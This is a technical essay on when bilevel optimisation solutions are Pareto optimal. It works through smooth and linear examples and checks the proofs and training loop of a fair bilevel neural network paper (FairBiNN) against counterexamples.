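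We can also show that the bilevel solution is not Pareto optimal without choosing a weight. Lowering x by 0.1 and raising y by 0.1 from that solution gives the point (0.3, −0.1), where both losses are lower, with F = 0.49 + 1.21 = 1.70 and G = 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925.

### Why only the ends of the front are possible

The small step lowers both F and G. The follower has already minimised G over y, so raising y by a small amount d raises G by only d², while lowering x reduces G. Raising y also lowers F by about 2.4d, which more than offsets the increase in F from lowering x.

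The same argument works for any smooth losses without constraints. Write F_x and F_y for the gradients of F in the leader's and the follower's variables, and likewise for G. At a bilevel solution G_y = 0, because the follower has optimised. Now move x by −δG_x and y by −εF_y, where δ and ε are small positive numbers. To first order, the losses change by

change in F ≈ −ε‖F_y‖² − δ F_x·G_x

change in G ≈ −δ‖G_x‖²

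If neither F_y nor G_x is zero, we can pick δ small enough compared with ε that F and G both decrease, with δ and ε both small enough that the second-order terms don't matter. The new point then dominates the bilevel solution.

So a bilevel solution can be Pareto optimal only if G_x = 0 or F_y = 0. If G_x = 0, the whole gradient of G is zero, since G_y is zero already. If F_y = 0, the leader's own optimality condition comes in. Suppose the follower's best response y(x) is unique and varies continuously, and the lower-level Hessian G_yy (the matrix of second derivatives of G in y) is invertible. Differentiating G_y(x, y(x)) = 0 gives dy/dx = −G_yy⁻¹G_yx, and the leader has nothing left to gain when

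F_x − G_xy G_yy⁻¹ F_y = 0

With F_y = 0 this leaves F_x = 0, so the whole gradient of F is zero.

A bilevel solution can satisfy the Pareto stationarity condition a∇F + b∇G = 0 only if ∇F or ∇G is zero. For convex losses, F or G is then at its unconstrained minimum, at one end of the Pareto front. Between the two ends, both gradients are non-zero and point in opposite directions, so no such point can be a bilevel solution. For non-convex losses the conclusion is weaker still, because a point with zero gradient may be a poor local minimum or a saddle.

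In the running example, ∇F = (−1.2, −2.4) and ∇G = (0.8, 0) at the bilevel solution. The leader's condition holds, since −1.2 − ½(−2.4) = 0. But the solution is not Pareto optimal, because the angle between the two gradients is about 117 degrees and would have to be 180.

Exceptions are rare, as moving the minimum of F shows. Let F = (x − p)² + (y − q)², with G as before. The follower still chooses y = −x/2, and the leader's best choice is x = (2p − q)/2.5. At this solution, the gradient of G vanishes only if x = 0, which requires q = 2p. The gradient of F vanishes only if (p, q) lies on the follower's line, which requires q = −p/2. For instance, with (p, q) = (1, 2) the bilevel solution is (0, 0), where G is zero, and with (1, −0.5) it is (1, −0.5), where F is zero. Unless q = 2p or q = −p/2, the solution is not Pareto optimal, as in the running example with (p, q) = (1, 1).

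Some problems satisfy the condition by design. If the leader's variables don't enter G, then G_x is always zero. A simple bilevel problem also has ∇G = 0 at its solution, because the lower level minimises G over every parameter. And if, for every x, the same y minimises both F and G, then F_y is zero wherever G_y is. F and G can still be minimised by different x, but the leader chooses x, so the solution has the lowest possible F.

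### The dispute over linear problems

The derivation doesn't cover linear problems, because a linear G has no curvature, so G_yy is zero and the solution lies on the constraints. Operations researchers debated the question for linear problems in the 1980s.

A link to Pareto optimality was attractive because it would have made bilevel problems much easier to solve. If the solution of a linear bilevel problem always lay on the Pareto front, one could find it by varying a single weight and solving an ordinary linear programme for each value. Migdalas and Pardalos (1996) point out in *Hierarchical and Bilevel Programming*, an editorial for a special issue, that even the linear bilevel problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method for all large cases.

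Bard proposed a method of this kind in *An Efficient Point Algorithm for a Linear Two-Stage Optimization Problem* (1983). It varies one parameter from 0 to 1 and solves the corresponding linear programme at each value. Ünlü adapted an algorithm for two-criteria problems to the linear bilevel problem in *A linear bilevel programming algorithm based on bicriteria programming* (1987).

A problem with one variable each shows what can go wrong. Let the leader choose x between 0 and 3 and the follower choose y between 0 and 2, with F = x − 2y and G = y − x. A linear loss is lowest at a corner of the allowed region, and here there are four:

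| Corner (x, y) | F | G | Would the follower choose this y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (3, 0) | 3 | −3 | yes |
| (0, 2) | −4 | 2 | no |
| (3, 2) | −1 | −1 | no |

For every x, the follower minimises G at y = 0. The leader's loss is then F = x, which is lowest at x = 0, so the bilevel solution is (0, 0). Both losses are lower by 1 at the corner (3, 2), so the bilevel solution is not Pareto optimal.

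Minimising wF + (1 − w)G, which equals (2w − 1)x + (1 − 3w)y, gives (3, 0) when w is below 1/3, (3, 2) when w is between 1/3 and 1/2, and (0, 2) when w is above 1/2. No weight gives the bilevel solution (0, 0), because (3, 2) dominates it. Of the three points, only (3, 0) respects the follower's choice, and F is 3 there, compared with 0 at the bilevel solution. A method that looks for the bilevel solution among Pareto-optimal points would therefore return the wrong answer here.

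Counterexamples to the published methods soon appeared. *A Note on: An Efficient Point Algorithm for a Linear Two-Stage Optimization Problem* (Haurie, Savard and White, 1990) showed that Bard's algorithm does not always converge to the solution. A 1987 report version adds that convergence would need further regularity conditions. Candler published a critical comment on Ünlü's algorithm in 1988. *A note on the optimality conditions for the bilevel programming problem* (Clark and Westerberg, 1988) gave a counterexample to necessary conditions proposed in earlier work and used a theorem from that work to explain the difficulty.

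Marcotte (1988), in *A note on a bilevel programming algorithm by Leblanc and Boyce*, found the same problem in transport planning. In the network design problem, a planner decides which roads to improve, and drivers then choose their own routes. LeBlanc and Boyce proposed an exact method for this problem in 1986 that relied on the two-criteria approach. Marcotte gives a counterexample showing that the bilevel solution is not always Pareto optimal.

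*A note on a linear bilevel programming algorithm based on bicriteria programming* (Wen and Hsu, 1989) gives a counterexample to both Bard and Ünlü, and proposes a condition on linear problems meant to be sufficient for the two-criteria algorithm to work. *Multicriteria Approach to Bilevel Optimization* (Fliege and Vicente, 2006) states the condition as d₁ᵀd₂ ≤ 0, where d₁ and d₂ list the costs of the leader's variables in F and in G. Roughly, the leader and follower should want the leader's variables to move in opposite directions. The four-corner problem satisfies this condition because x has cost 1 in F and −1 in G, which makes the product −1. Its solution is still not Pareto optimal, so the condition isn't sufficient.

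In *On the Pareto-optimality of Solutions to the Linear Bilevel Programming Problem* (1990), published in a journal as *A note on the Pareto optimality of solutions to the linear bilevel programming problem* (1991), Marcotte and Savard show that no general assumption about the two cost functions can guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution. Whatever the leader's and follower's objectives, one can design constraints that make the solution worse for both than some other feasible point.

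The result has an exception, at least in the usual version of the problem, where every constraint applies to the follower. If F and G are the same function, or if the cost coefficients of the follower's variables in F are a positive multiple of those in G, the follower already picks the y that the leader would pick. The bilevel solution then minimises F over x and y jointly, so barring ties it is Pareto optimal. The result applies only when the leader and follower disagree about y, as they did in the smooth case.

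Constraints can also make the bilevel solution Pareto optimal. Suppose F = x − 2y as before, but G = y + x/2, with x between 0 and 2 and y between 2 − x and 3. The follower picks the lowest allowed y, which is 2 − x. This gives the leader F = 3x − 4, so the leader chooses x = 0, and the solution is (0, 2) with F = −4 and G = 2. This is a compromise between the lowest possible F, which is −6 at (0, 3), and the lowest possible G, which is 1 at (2, 0). It is Pareto optimal because any allowed point with F at most −4 and G at most 2 would need y ≥ 2 + x/2 and y ≤ 2 − x/2, which only (0, 2) satisfies. The small step from the smooth case no longer works because the constraint stops the follower from lowering y while G still has a nonzero slope in y.

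### What Migdalas's conditions ask of the losses

The linear results show that cost functions alone cannot guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution, but particular problems can still have one. In 1995 Athanasios Migdalas derived conditions under which a Stackelberg solution is Pareto optimal, and argued that the two-criteria approach was therefore not necessarily obsolete. In an editorial a year later, he and Pardalos wrote that the approach can be justified in some special cases but is generally inadequate.

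The conditions became important for machine learning because Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues rest their claim of Pareto optimality for fair neural networks on them. They don't restate Migdalas's conditions. To apply his result, they set out to prove two properties of their losses:

- for each x, the follower has a single best response;
- if G is no higher at one setting of the parameters than at another, then F is no higher there either.

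The running example has a single best response, but its solution is not Pareto optimal, so that property is not enough by itself. The other property is more or less enough, but it is extremely strong. If it holds for every pair of settings, two settings with equal G must have equal F, so F is a non-decreasing function of G. Minimising G then also minimises F, so the Pareto front is a single point and there is no trade-off. The running example violates this property, since going from (1, 1) to (0, 0) lowers G from 3.25 to 0 and raises F from 0 to 2. The loan example violates it too, since a network that approves everybody has a lower G and a much higher F than one that predicts repayment well but approves the two groups at different rates.

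The property could hold in a small region even if it fails overall. For example, near a point where the two gradients point the same way, most small steps that lower G also lower F. But the gradients are opposed at a Pareto-optimal compromise, so the property fails at the points a developer would want to reach.

The first-order argument implies that, for smooth losses without constraints, any conditions of this kind would have to force ∇F or ∇G to vanish at the solution. They could identify problems in which the bilevel solution is at one end of the front, but they couldn't make that solution a balanced compromise between accuracy and fairness.

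### An order in which the bilevel solution does win

Fliege and Vicente write that it should be no surprise if another point beats a bilevel solution on both losses, because the hierarchy between the levels naturally leads to this. Ordinary dominance compares only the values of F and G, not which level controls which variable. Fliege and Vicente therefore looked for a different way of comparing points, under which the undominated points are exactly the bilevel solutions.

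Fülöp noticed in 1993 that two criteria are too few to express a bilevel problem as a multiobjective one. *Connections Between Single-Level and Bilevel Multiobjective Optimization* (Ruuska, Miettinen and Wiecek, 2011) generalises his theorem. With a single leader variable x, the theorem amounts to minimising x, −x and the follower's objective G at once. Any change in x makes either x or −x worse, so one point can dominate another only if both have the same x and the first has a lower G. The undominated points are therefore exactly those where the follower has chosen optimally. In the running example, they form the line y = −x/2. The leader may choose from these points, but the three criteria don't determine which one it likes best.

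Fliege and Vicente's order adds the leader's preference. A point (x, y) beats a point (x′, y′) if one of these holds:

- x = x′ and G(x, y) < G(x′, y′);
- y is a best response to x, and F(x, y) < F(x′, y′).

They prove that a point solves the bilevel problem if and only if no other point beats it in this sense. This follows almost directly from the definition. If y is not a best response to x, a better response with the same x beats the point. If y is a best response but the leader could do better, the leader's better option beats it.

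In the running example, the weighted-sum point (10/67, 13/67) has lower F and lower G than the bilevel solution (0.4, −0.2). It still doesn't beat the bilevel solution in this order, because the two points have different x and 13/67 is not the follower's best response to 10/67. The point (10/67, −5/67), where the follower has optimised and G is 0.02, beats the weighted-sum point. The bilevel solution beats that point in turn, because its F is 1.80 rather than 1.88, and no point beats the bilevel solution.

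The bilevel solution beats (10/67, −5/67), which beats the weighted-sum point, but the bilevel solution doesn't beat the weighted-sum point. An order should normally be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Ruuska and colleagues prove with an example of their own that Fliege and Vicente's order isn't, which makes it awkward to use in a solver. Comparing two points also takes a lot of computation, because one has to know whether y is a best response. They note that in the worst case this takes as much work as solving an optimisation problem.

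To avoid some of that computation, Fliege and Vicente replace the best-response test with a gradient test. They compare points by the four criteria x, F, G and ‖G_y‖, the size of the follower's gradient. One point now beats another if it has the same x and a lower G, or if it has a lower F and a ‖G_y‖ that is no larger. They prove that any point unbeaten in this order solves the bilevel problem.

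They state this in one direction only. The converse also holds when G is convex in y, because G_y is then zero only at a best response. A bilevel solution has ‖G_y‖ = 0, so a point with a lower F could dominate it only if ‖G_y‖ = 0 there too. The leader could then choose that point and would prefer it, which contradicts the optimality of the bilevel solution. When G is not convex in y, as in a neural network, the converse can fail. A saddle point of G also has G_y = 0, and if F is lower there, it dominates the bilevel solution.

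"Four criteria" also understates the size of the problem, because the whole vector x counts as one criterion. If the leader controls a million parameters, each point has 1,000,003 coordinates to compare.

Fliege and Vicente also show that no weighted sum of the four criteria respects the new order unless every weight is zero. They also test splitting the order into its two parts, each with its own weights, on a problem with F = y and G = (y − x²)²/2. The follower chooses y = x², so the solution is (0, 0). Linear weights return either the whole curve y = x² or no solution, but a quadratic function of the criteria, q₁x² + q₃G² with positive q₁ and q₃, has its only minimum at (0, 0).

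That success is a coincidence, since F doesn't appear in the quadratic function. If F is changed to y − 2x, the bilevel solution moves to (1, 1), but the minimum of the quadratic function stays at (0, 0). Fliege and Vicente say that the right function and parameters seem to depend heavily on the problem. Their theorem characterises bilevel solutions but doesn't yet provide a general way to find them.

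Ruuska and colleagues find special cases where a simpler comparison of just the two points is enough. In one of them, every upper-level loss that depends on y is also a lower-level loss. This case comes from problems where an engineer designs a plant and then works out how to control it. The investment cost depends only on the design, and the control problem already includes the designer's other objectives. Again, the difficulty disappears when the upper level has no y-dependent loss of its own.

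### Two parties or one designer

How much a better point matters depends on who could reach it. Suppose the leader and the follower in the running example are separate people, and the leader tries for the weighted-sum point by setting x = 10/67. The follower then chooses y freely. The weighted-sum value y = 13/67 would give G = 0.09, but y = −5/67 gives G = 0.02, so the follower picks −5/67. The leader ends up with F = 1.88, which is worse than the 1.80 of the bilevel solution. A leader who expects this will set x = 0.4.

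The four-corner problem has the same structure. If the leader moved to x = 3, the follower would gain 3 and the leader would lose 3. The follower could then choose y = 2, which would leave both better off than at (0, 0). But the follower would already have its gain, and raising y would only reduce it. Without a way to commit the follower in advance, the leader does best to stay at x = 0.

In a real game, the bilevel solution can be the correct answer even though both sides would prefer another outcome. It is the best the leader can get from a follower who makes no promises. To do better, the two need an agreement that both will keep. *A note on efficient solutions for the linear bilevel programming problem* (1999) reports that linear bilevel solutions are frequently not Pareto optimal, and suggests using bargaining models to reach the Pareto front. These models assume cooperation, which the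 original problem does not. Migdalas and Pardalos also describe a cooperative version by Wen and Lin, in which the leader and follower set goals together once they find that their solution is inefficient. A government that pays farmers to use less fertiliser could likewise write the amount into a contract and inspect the fields.

A developer who trains one network has nobody else to agree with, so they can set x = 10/67 and y = 13/67 and stop training. The fairness layers won't then move to −5/67. The variable y has to be a best response only because the developer wrote the problem that way. In the running example, dropping this requirement cuts F by a third at the same G, so keeping it only hurts a developer who cares about both losses.

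To improve on a bilevel solution, a developer can compute the gradients of both losses over all the parameters, including the fairness layers' effect on F and the accuracy layers' effect on G. If neither gradient is zero and they are not exactly opposed, a small enough step in a suitable direction lowers both losses. Repeating such steps leads away from the bilevel solution and towards a Pareto-stationary point. The developer gives up the condition that the follower has optimised, but that condition had no value of its own.

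A single developer should still keep the condition in some cases, such as when somebody else will move last. If a company releases a model and expects its users to retrain some of the layers for their own purposes, those users are a real follower, and a good setting is of little use if their retraining would undo it.

The other case is when the developer doesn't care about G for its own sake. In hyperparameter tuning, G is the error on the training data and F is the error on separate validation data, which stands in for future performance. One could probably lower both by fitting the parameters to the two datasets together. That point would dominate the bilevel solution, but its low F would no longer indicate future performance, because the network would have been trained on the validation data. The lower level is useful here because it keeps the parameters from being fitted to F directly.

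## Does the proof of Pareto optimality for fair bilevel networks hold?

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues claim to prove that their Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN) reaches Pareto-optimal solutions and that it does at least as well as weighted-sum training. Neither proof works, because the first relies on a theorem that fails whenever the losses conflict, and the second contains an inequality in the wrong direction. The training loop also solves a different problem from the one in the theorems.

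### The network and its training loop

FairBiNN's accuracy layers are the leader's variables x, and its fairness layers are the follower's variables y. For tables of data about people, the network has two fully connected accuracy layers, then one to three fairness layers, then one more accuracy layer. The follower's loss is the demographic-parity loss:

G = |average output for group 0 − average output for group 1|

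Demographic parity means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Average outputs are a differentiable but inexact stand-in for those rates. If half of one group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5, then G is zero. But a bank that approves applicants scoring above 0.6 would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

The printed algorithm starts from random x and y and repeats these steps:

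1. Draw a batch of examples, compute F at the current x and y, and update x ← x − η_x F_x(x, y).
2. Draw another batch, compute G at the new x and the current y, and update y ← y − η_y G_y(x, y).

Here η_x and η_y are the learning rates of the two sets of layers. The loop ends when training converges or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The paper's text describes a different method, in which the leader unrolls the follower's optimisation for a fixed number of steps and backpropagates through it. Unrolling treats the follower's updated y as a function of x, so the leader's gradient includes the effect of x on y. In the running example, one follower step gives y − 2η_y(y + x/2), which falls by η_y for each unit increase in x, so the leader would add −η_y F_y to its gradient. The printed algorithm has no such term. The reported timings also fit the printed algorithm. An epoch on the Adult census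 data takes 0.62 seconds, against 0.60 for the weighted sum, and unrolling would need extra passes through the network for each follower step.

### Why a fairer network need not be more accurate

To apply Migdalas's result, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.6 that if G is no higher at (x̂, ŷ) than at (x, y), then neither is F. This can't be true of conflicting losses, so a proof from general properties of neural networks must contain an error.

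The theorem assumes that F is strictly convex in x near its local optimum, which means that it curves upwards in every direction. It also assumes that the fairness layers differ by at most a small ε between the two points, and that every layer has bounded outputs. The proof uses the bounded outputs to show that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that when the parameters change, the output changes by at most a constant L times as much. None of these assumptions connects F to G. Lipschitz continuity limits the size of a change in F but not its sign.

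The proof changes the two sets of layers one at a time. Moving the fairness layers from y to ŷ changes F by at most Lε. For the accuracy layers, the proof assumes that x̂ is closer than x to the optimum of F, on the grounds that G has fallen and training uses G to update the parameters. This assumes what the theorem was supposed to prove. It also doesn't match the training loop, where G updates only y.

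The running example gives a counterexample. Lowering x from 0.4 to 0.3 with y fixed at −0.2 reduces G from 0.16 to 0.09 but raises F from 1.80 to 1.93, because x moves away from 1. The assumptions all hold here, since F is strictly convex in x, y doesn't move, and both losses are Lipschitz on any bounded region.

Being closer to the optimum wouldn't guarantee a lower objective value anyway. With two leader variables and F = x₁² + 100x₂², the point (0, 0.5) is closer to the optimum than (1, 0), but F is 25 at (0, 0.5) and 1 at (1, 0).

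Combining the two changes gives F(x̂, ŷ) ≤ F(x, y) + Lε. The proof then drops Lε because ε is small. But the theorem depends on whether F rises at all, and this bound allows F to rise by up to Lε. For example, at x = 1, which minimises F for every y, a fairness step from y = 0 to y = −0.05 lowers G from 1.25 to 1.20 but raises F from 1.00 to 1.10. Further steps bring y to its best response, −0.5, where F is 2.25.

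### Why one gradient step is not a best response

Theorem 3.7 is meant to show that the follower has a single best response. According to the theorem, one small enough gradient step on y reaches the unique minimiser of G for the current x. The proof shows only that the step lowers G, which is a standard result for smooth losses and does not imply that the step reaches a minimum.

In the running example with x = 1 and y = 0, a step with learning rate η_y moves y to −η_y. The theorem allows learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so −0.1 and −0.2 would each have to be the only minimiser, but the minimiser is −0.5. The uniqueness argument applies the same inequality to another possible minimiser, although the inequality only compares the new y with the old one.

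In a real network, a unique best response is even less likely. G is zero whenever the two group averages are equal, and a fairness layer has many weights with which to satisfy that one equation. The absolute value also gives G a kink at zero, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap closes, and a gradient step near the minimum may not even decrease G. For example, if G were |y|, a step of 0.1 from y = 0.05 would land on −0.05, and the next would return to 0.05.

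Theorem 3.8 combines these two theorems with Migdalas's result to conclude that minimising F and G as a two-criteria problem is equivalent to the bilevel problem. Its proof adds no new argument, so it fails along with them. The claim is also false in the running example, whose only bilevel solution is not Pareto optimal, so better proofs of the supporting theorems would not make it true.

### The comparison with the weighted sum

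Theorem 3.9 compares the two training methods directly. Let B be the solution that bilevel training reaches and L the solution that weighted-sum training reaches. The abstract states that the loss of the bilevel method is bounded by the loss of the weighted sum. The theorem itself is vaguer, and concludes only that the bilevel method "may be better" on F under certain conditions. But the proof does aim at a definite inequality, F(B) ≤ F(L), and gets there like this:

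F(B) = F(B) + λG(B) − λG(B)

≤ F(B) + λG(B) − λG(L)

≤ F(L) + λG(L) − λG(L) = F(L)

The step to the second line requires G(L) ≤ G(B). The stated justification is that L minimises G, but L minimises F + λG. With λ = 1 in the running example, G is 0.47 at the weighted-sum solution and 0.16 at the bilevel solution, so this step fails.

The step to the third line needs F(B) + λG(B) ≤ F(L) + λG(L). The justification given is that L minimises F + λG, but that would imply the reverse inequality.

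Using the correct inequality gives a different result:

F(B) ≥ F(L) + λ(G(L) − G(B))

So if the bilevel solution is at least as fair as the weighted-sum solution, its prediction loss can't be lower. This is the Pareto guarantee for weighted sums, which requires L to be a global minimiser.

The claimed bound also fails numerically. In the running example, F is 1.80 at the bilevel solution and 0.76 at the weighted-sum solution with λ = 1. The bound holds only when λ is above about 11.5, where nearly all the weight is on G. The theorem doesn't allow such a large λ, because it sets λ equal to the follower's learning rate, which must be below 1 for the follower's steps to converge in this example.

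The same condition is odd for the paper's own networks. For Adult, the fairness layers have a learning rate of 0.00001. With λ equal to that rate, a weighted sum almost ignores fairness. Since G is at most 1 when outputs lie between 0 and 1, the prediction loss at the weighted sum's global minimum is within 0.00001 of the lowest that any parameters can reach, so no other method could noticeably improve on it.

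The running example does not meet every assumption of the theorem. Its two losses have similar scales, and λ can match the follower's learning rate, but the theorem also requires the accuracy layers to be over-parameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data whatever the fairness layers do. The example's single leader variable can only reduce F to (y − 1)² for a given y, which is above zero unless y = 1.

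Over-parameterisation would make the bound true, but only trivially. If the accuracy layers can fit every training label, they can bring F to its lowest possible value, and weighted-sum training cannot lower it further. But a network that reproduces every label also reproduces the gap between the groups in those labels, so the fairness layers would have changed nothing on the training data.

The assumption also conflicts with the strict convexity that Theorem 3.6 assumes. The proof of Theorem 3.9 uses a whole set of accuracy parameters that all reach the optimum. For instance, F = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² is minimised at every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so it is flat along that line and not strictly convex there. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues point out that over-parameterised networks often have locally convex regions around their minima, but convexity is weaker than strict convexity. In general,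 then, a network with such a continuous set of optima satisfies the assumption behind Theorem 3.9 but violates the one behind Theorem 3.6.

### What the loop converges to

The theorems concern the bilevel solution, but the loop as printed targets a different point. If it converges, neither update changes its own layers, so F_x = 0 and G_y = 0. These are the conditions for a Nash point, or at least a local one.

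In the running example, the loop therefore ends at (1, −0.5), where both losses are higher than at the bilevel solution, because the leader's update does not account for y falling as x rises. Including that effect requires the hypergradient, which takes more computation.

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) uses the same alternating loop to choose a neural network's architecture by bilevel optimisation. Here x is the architecture, y is the network's weights, F is the loss on validation data and G is the loss on training data. The paper calls the loop a first-order approximation because it treats the current weights as if they were already the best response to the architecture. The loop ran faster than the paper's fuller method but found worse architectures.

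Their toy problem, in the notation used here, is F = xy − 2x + 1 and G = (y − x)². The follower picks y = x, which leaves the leader with (x − 1)², so the solution is (1, 1) with F = 0. In the alternating loop, the leader uses only the partial derivative F_x = y − 2, which is zero only at y = 2, and the follower's condition y = x then gives x = 2. *RARTS* (2020) solves this by hand and calls (2, 2) a spurious equilibrium. F is 1 there instead of 0, but G is zero at both points, so a developer who checked only the lower level's fit wouldn't notice the problem.

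The two kinds of solution sometimes coincide. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) shows that in zero-sum games, where G = −F, every stable Nash point is also a local Stackelberg solution. In that case F_y = −G_y, which is zero once the follower has optimised, so the response of y has no first-order effect on F and the leader can ignore it. Fairness and accuracy conflict, but they aren't zero-sum, because a more accurate network isn't necessarily less fair by the same amount.

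Fiez and colleagues also have the leader learn more slowly than the follower, which gives the follower time to respond. In FairBiNN, the leader learns faster. On the tabular datasets, the leader's learning rate is 0.001 and the follower's is 0.00001. On one social-network dataset, the follower's rate is 100,000 times smaller than the leader's.

Recent experiments outside fairness show the same failure. In the benchmark from *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026), plain gradient play never reached the local Stackelberg solution, while a method that computes the leader's full gradient reached it in every run. The plain methods all ended with the same average error, 0.213, which suggests that they settled at a wrong point and were not just slow. In an example from *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov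 Regularization* (2026), a leader that ignores the follower's response converges to a point that isn't even stationary for the bilevel problem, while a leader that accounts for the response finds the global minimum.

### How can a learning rate set the trade-off?

A Nash point doesn't depend on the learning rates. The running example ends at (1, −0.5) for any η_x and η_y small enough for training to converge. But Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues produce their trade-off curves by training with different learning rates for the fairness layers.

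One possible explanation is that training stops before it converges. Suppose the running example starts at (1, 1), where F is zero, and runs for 100 rounds. F_x is zero at x = 1, so x stays there and only y moves:

| Fairness learning rate η_y | y after 100 rounds | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 2.51 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

These three points only show how far y progressed, although they look like a trade-off curve. Weighted sums beat all three. Setting λ = 0.1 gives F = 0.04 and G = 2.40, and λ = 0.5 gives F = 0.40 and G = 0.99.

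FairBiNN's settings make early stopping plausible. Adult has about 30,000 training examples, so 50 epochs with batches of 100 come to about 15,000 steps. The network uses Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a weight usually moves by at most about the learning rate per step. Each fairness weight can therefore move by at most roughly 0.15 over the whole run, while weights in the accuracy layers can move 100 times as far.

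The other possibility is that there is no Nash point to converge to. Suppose both sets of layers control the same output, o = x + y, with F = (o − 1)² and G = o². The leader is satisfied only when o = 1 and the follower only when o = 0, so they never both stop. Each accuracy step pushes the output up in proportion to η_x(1 − o), and each fairness step pushes it down in proportion to η_y o. For small steps, these balance at

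o = η_x / (η_x + η_y)

The weighted sum F + λG is lowest at o = 1/(1 + λ), which is the same point if λ = η_y/η_x, so the ratio of the learning rates acts as the weight here. With equal rates, the output settles near 0.5, where F = G = 0.25. If the fairness rate is a tenth of the accuracy rate, the output settles near 0.91, where F = 0.008 and G = 0.83. Meanwhile, x keeps rising and y keeps falling by the same amount, so the losses look converged while the parameters drift apart.

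All of these outputs are Pareto optimal, but the loop finds them by in effect optimising a weighted sum. The bilevel problem has a different solution, because the follower always sets y = −x, which makes the output 0 and F equal to 1 whatever the leader chooses.

A real network probably falls somewhere between these cases, and Adam's rescaling breaks the exact link between learning rates and weights. The appendix also lists a separate trade-off parameter, set to 100 or 1,000 and varied up to 6,000 in a sensitivity test, which does not appear in the printed loop. In seven of the eight experimental settings, multiplying this parameter by the fairness learning rate gives exactly the learning rate of the other layers, which suggests that it multiplies G. But Adam would cancel almost all of the effect of multiplying a loss by a constant, and the paper reports that raising the parameter makes the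 network fairer and less accurate. Either the parameter enters in some other way or the code differs from the printed loop.

### Limits, corrections and what remains

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory gives no absolute guarantee that the final model is fair, only a comparison with the weighted sum. They don't analyse whether the algorithm converges, and they optimise only for demographic parity, although real applications may need several fairness criteria at once.

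They also wrongly exclude softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities over several classes, from the theory on the grounds that it is not Lipschitz continuous. With two classes, softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, and they themselves prove that the sigmoid is Lipschitz with constant 0.25. Softmax with more classes is Lipschitz too. They exclude attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, for the same reason. Standard attention is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs, but it is over bounded ones, and they already assume that every layer's output is bounded. So their assumptions allow more architectures than they think, but this doesn't repair the theorems.

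The preprint and the published version contain the same theorems. In the submission checklist, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues answer yes when asked whether every theoretical result has a complete and correct proof. The conference's page for their paper carries no correction, and the abstract there still describes the solutions as proven Pareto optimal.

The training loop can still be useful as a heuristic. It takes about as much compute as a weighted sum, and it lets a developer choose a separate optimiser and learning rate for each loss. It also confines the gradient of the fairness loss G to a few layers, so G can't directly change the rest of the network. A weighted sum could also restrict the fairness gradient to those layers, while still training them on F.

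The position of the fairness layers may matter more than which set of layers leads. The last hidden layer was the best position in the reported tests. The output layer belongs to the accuracy set, so it can widen any remaining gap between the groups, but it can't recover information that the fairness layers have removed.

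## What does strict priority between two losses guarantee?

A sound proof of Pareto optimality exists for the simple bilevel problem, which minimises F over the set of θ that minimise G. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues pose a different problem, which the proof does not cover.

Let θ* be a solution, and let g* be the lowest value of G. Suppose some θ′ dominates θ*. Then G(θ′) ≤ G(θ*) = g*, so θ′ also minimises G. Dominance then requires F(θ′) < F(θ*). But θ* has the lowest F among all minimisers of G, so no such θ′ exists.

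The proof needs no convexity and no smoothness. It does need θ* to exist and to be a global solution at both levels.

Strict priority also puts the solution θ* at one end of the Pareto front, because no point has a lower G. Every other point on the front has a higher G and a lower F. In the running example the solution is (0, 0). Swapping the two losses gives the other end, (1, 1), so strict priority can't produce any of the points in between.

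### When the follower can always reach the minimum

The proof extends to some problems with split parameters. Suppose that for every x the follower can reduce G to g*. Then y is a best response to x exactly when the pair (x, y) minimises G over both sets of variables. The constraint is therefore the same as in the simple bilevel problem, so the solution is Pareto optimal, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

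The running example fails this condition because the follower can't change the term x². Without that term, G = (y + x/2)², and the follower can bring G to zero for any x. The bilevel solution is still x = 0.4 and y = −0.2, with F = 1.80, but no point dominates it now that G is 0 there.

Fair bilevel networks meet the condition because their fairness layers can always reduce the gap between the groups to zero, whatever the accuracy layers do. With all their weights at zero, the fairness layers pass on the same values for every applicant, so everyone gets the same output. An exact bilevel solution, if one exists, is therefore Pareto optimal. It has the lowest prediction loss of any network with no gap in average outputs, so it does not trade one loss against the other, and the published training loop does not search for this solution.

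### The weighted sum as λ grows

Raising λ in a weighted sum also pushes the solution towards the end of the front where G is lowest. Let θ_λ be a global minimiser of F + λG. It does at least as well on the sum as θ* does, so F(θ_λ) + λG(θ_λ) ≤ F(θ*) + λg*. Rearranging gives

G(θ_λ) − g* ≤ (F(θ*) − F(θ_λ)) / λ

The left side can't be negative, so F(θ_λ) is never above F(θ*). If F is bounded below, the right side shrinks to zero as λ grows. If the losses are also continuous, any limit of θ_λ solves the bilevel problem.

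Whether a finite λ is enough for the weighted sum F + λG to reach the bilevel solution depends on the shape of G at the edge of its set of minimisers. In the toy problem of Reisizadeh and colleagues, F = (θ − 2)² and G = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, and the bilevel solution is θ = 1. Because G has a kink there, the weighted sum has its minimum at θ = 1 for every λ of 1 or more. For smaller λ, the minimum is at θ = 2 − λ.

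A smooth loss with the same minimisers, G = max(0, |θ| − 1)², behaves differently. To the right of 1, the slope of the weighted sum is 2(θ − 2) + 2λ(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 1 + 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | θ with the kinked G | θ with the smooth G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

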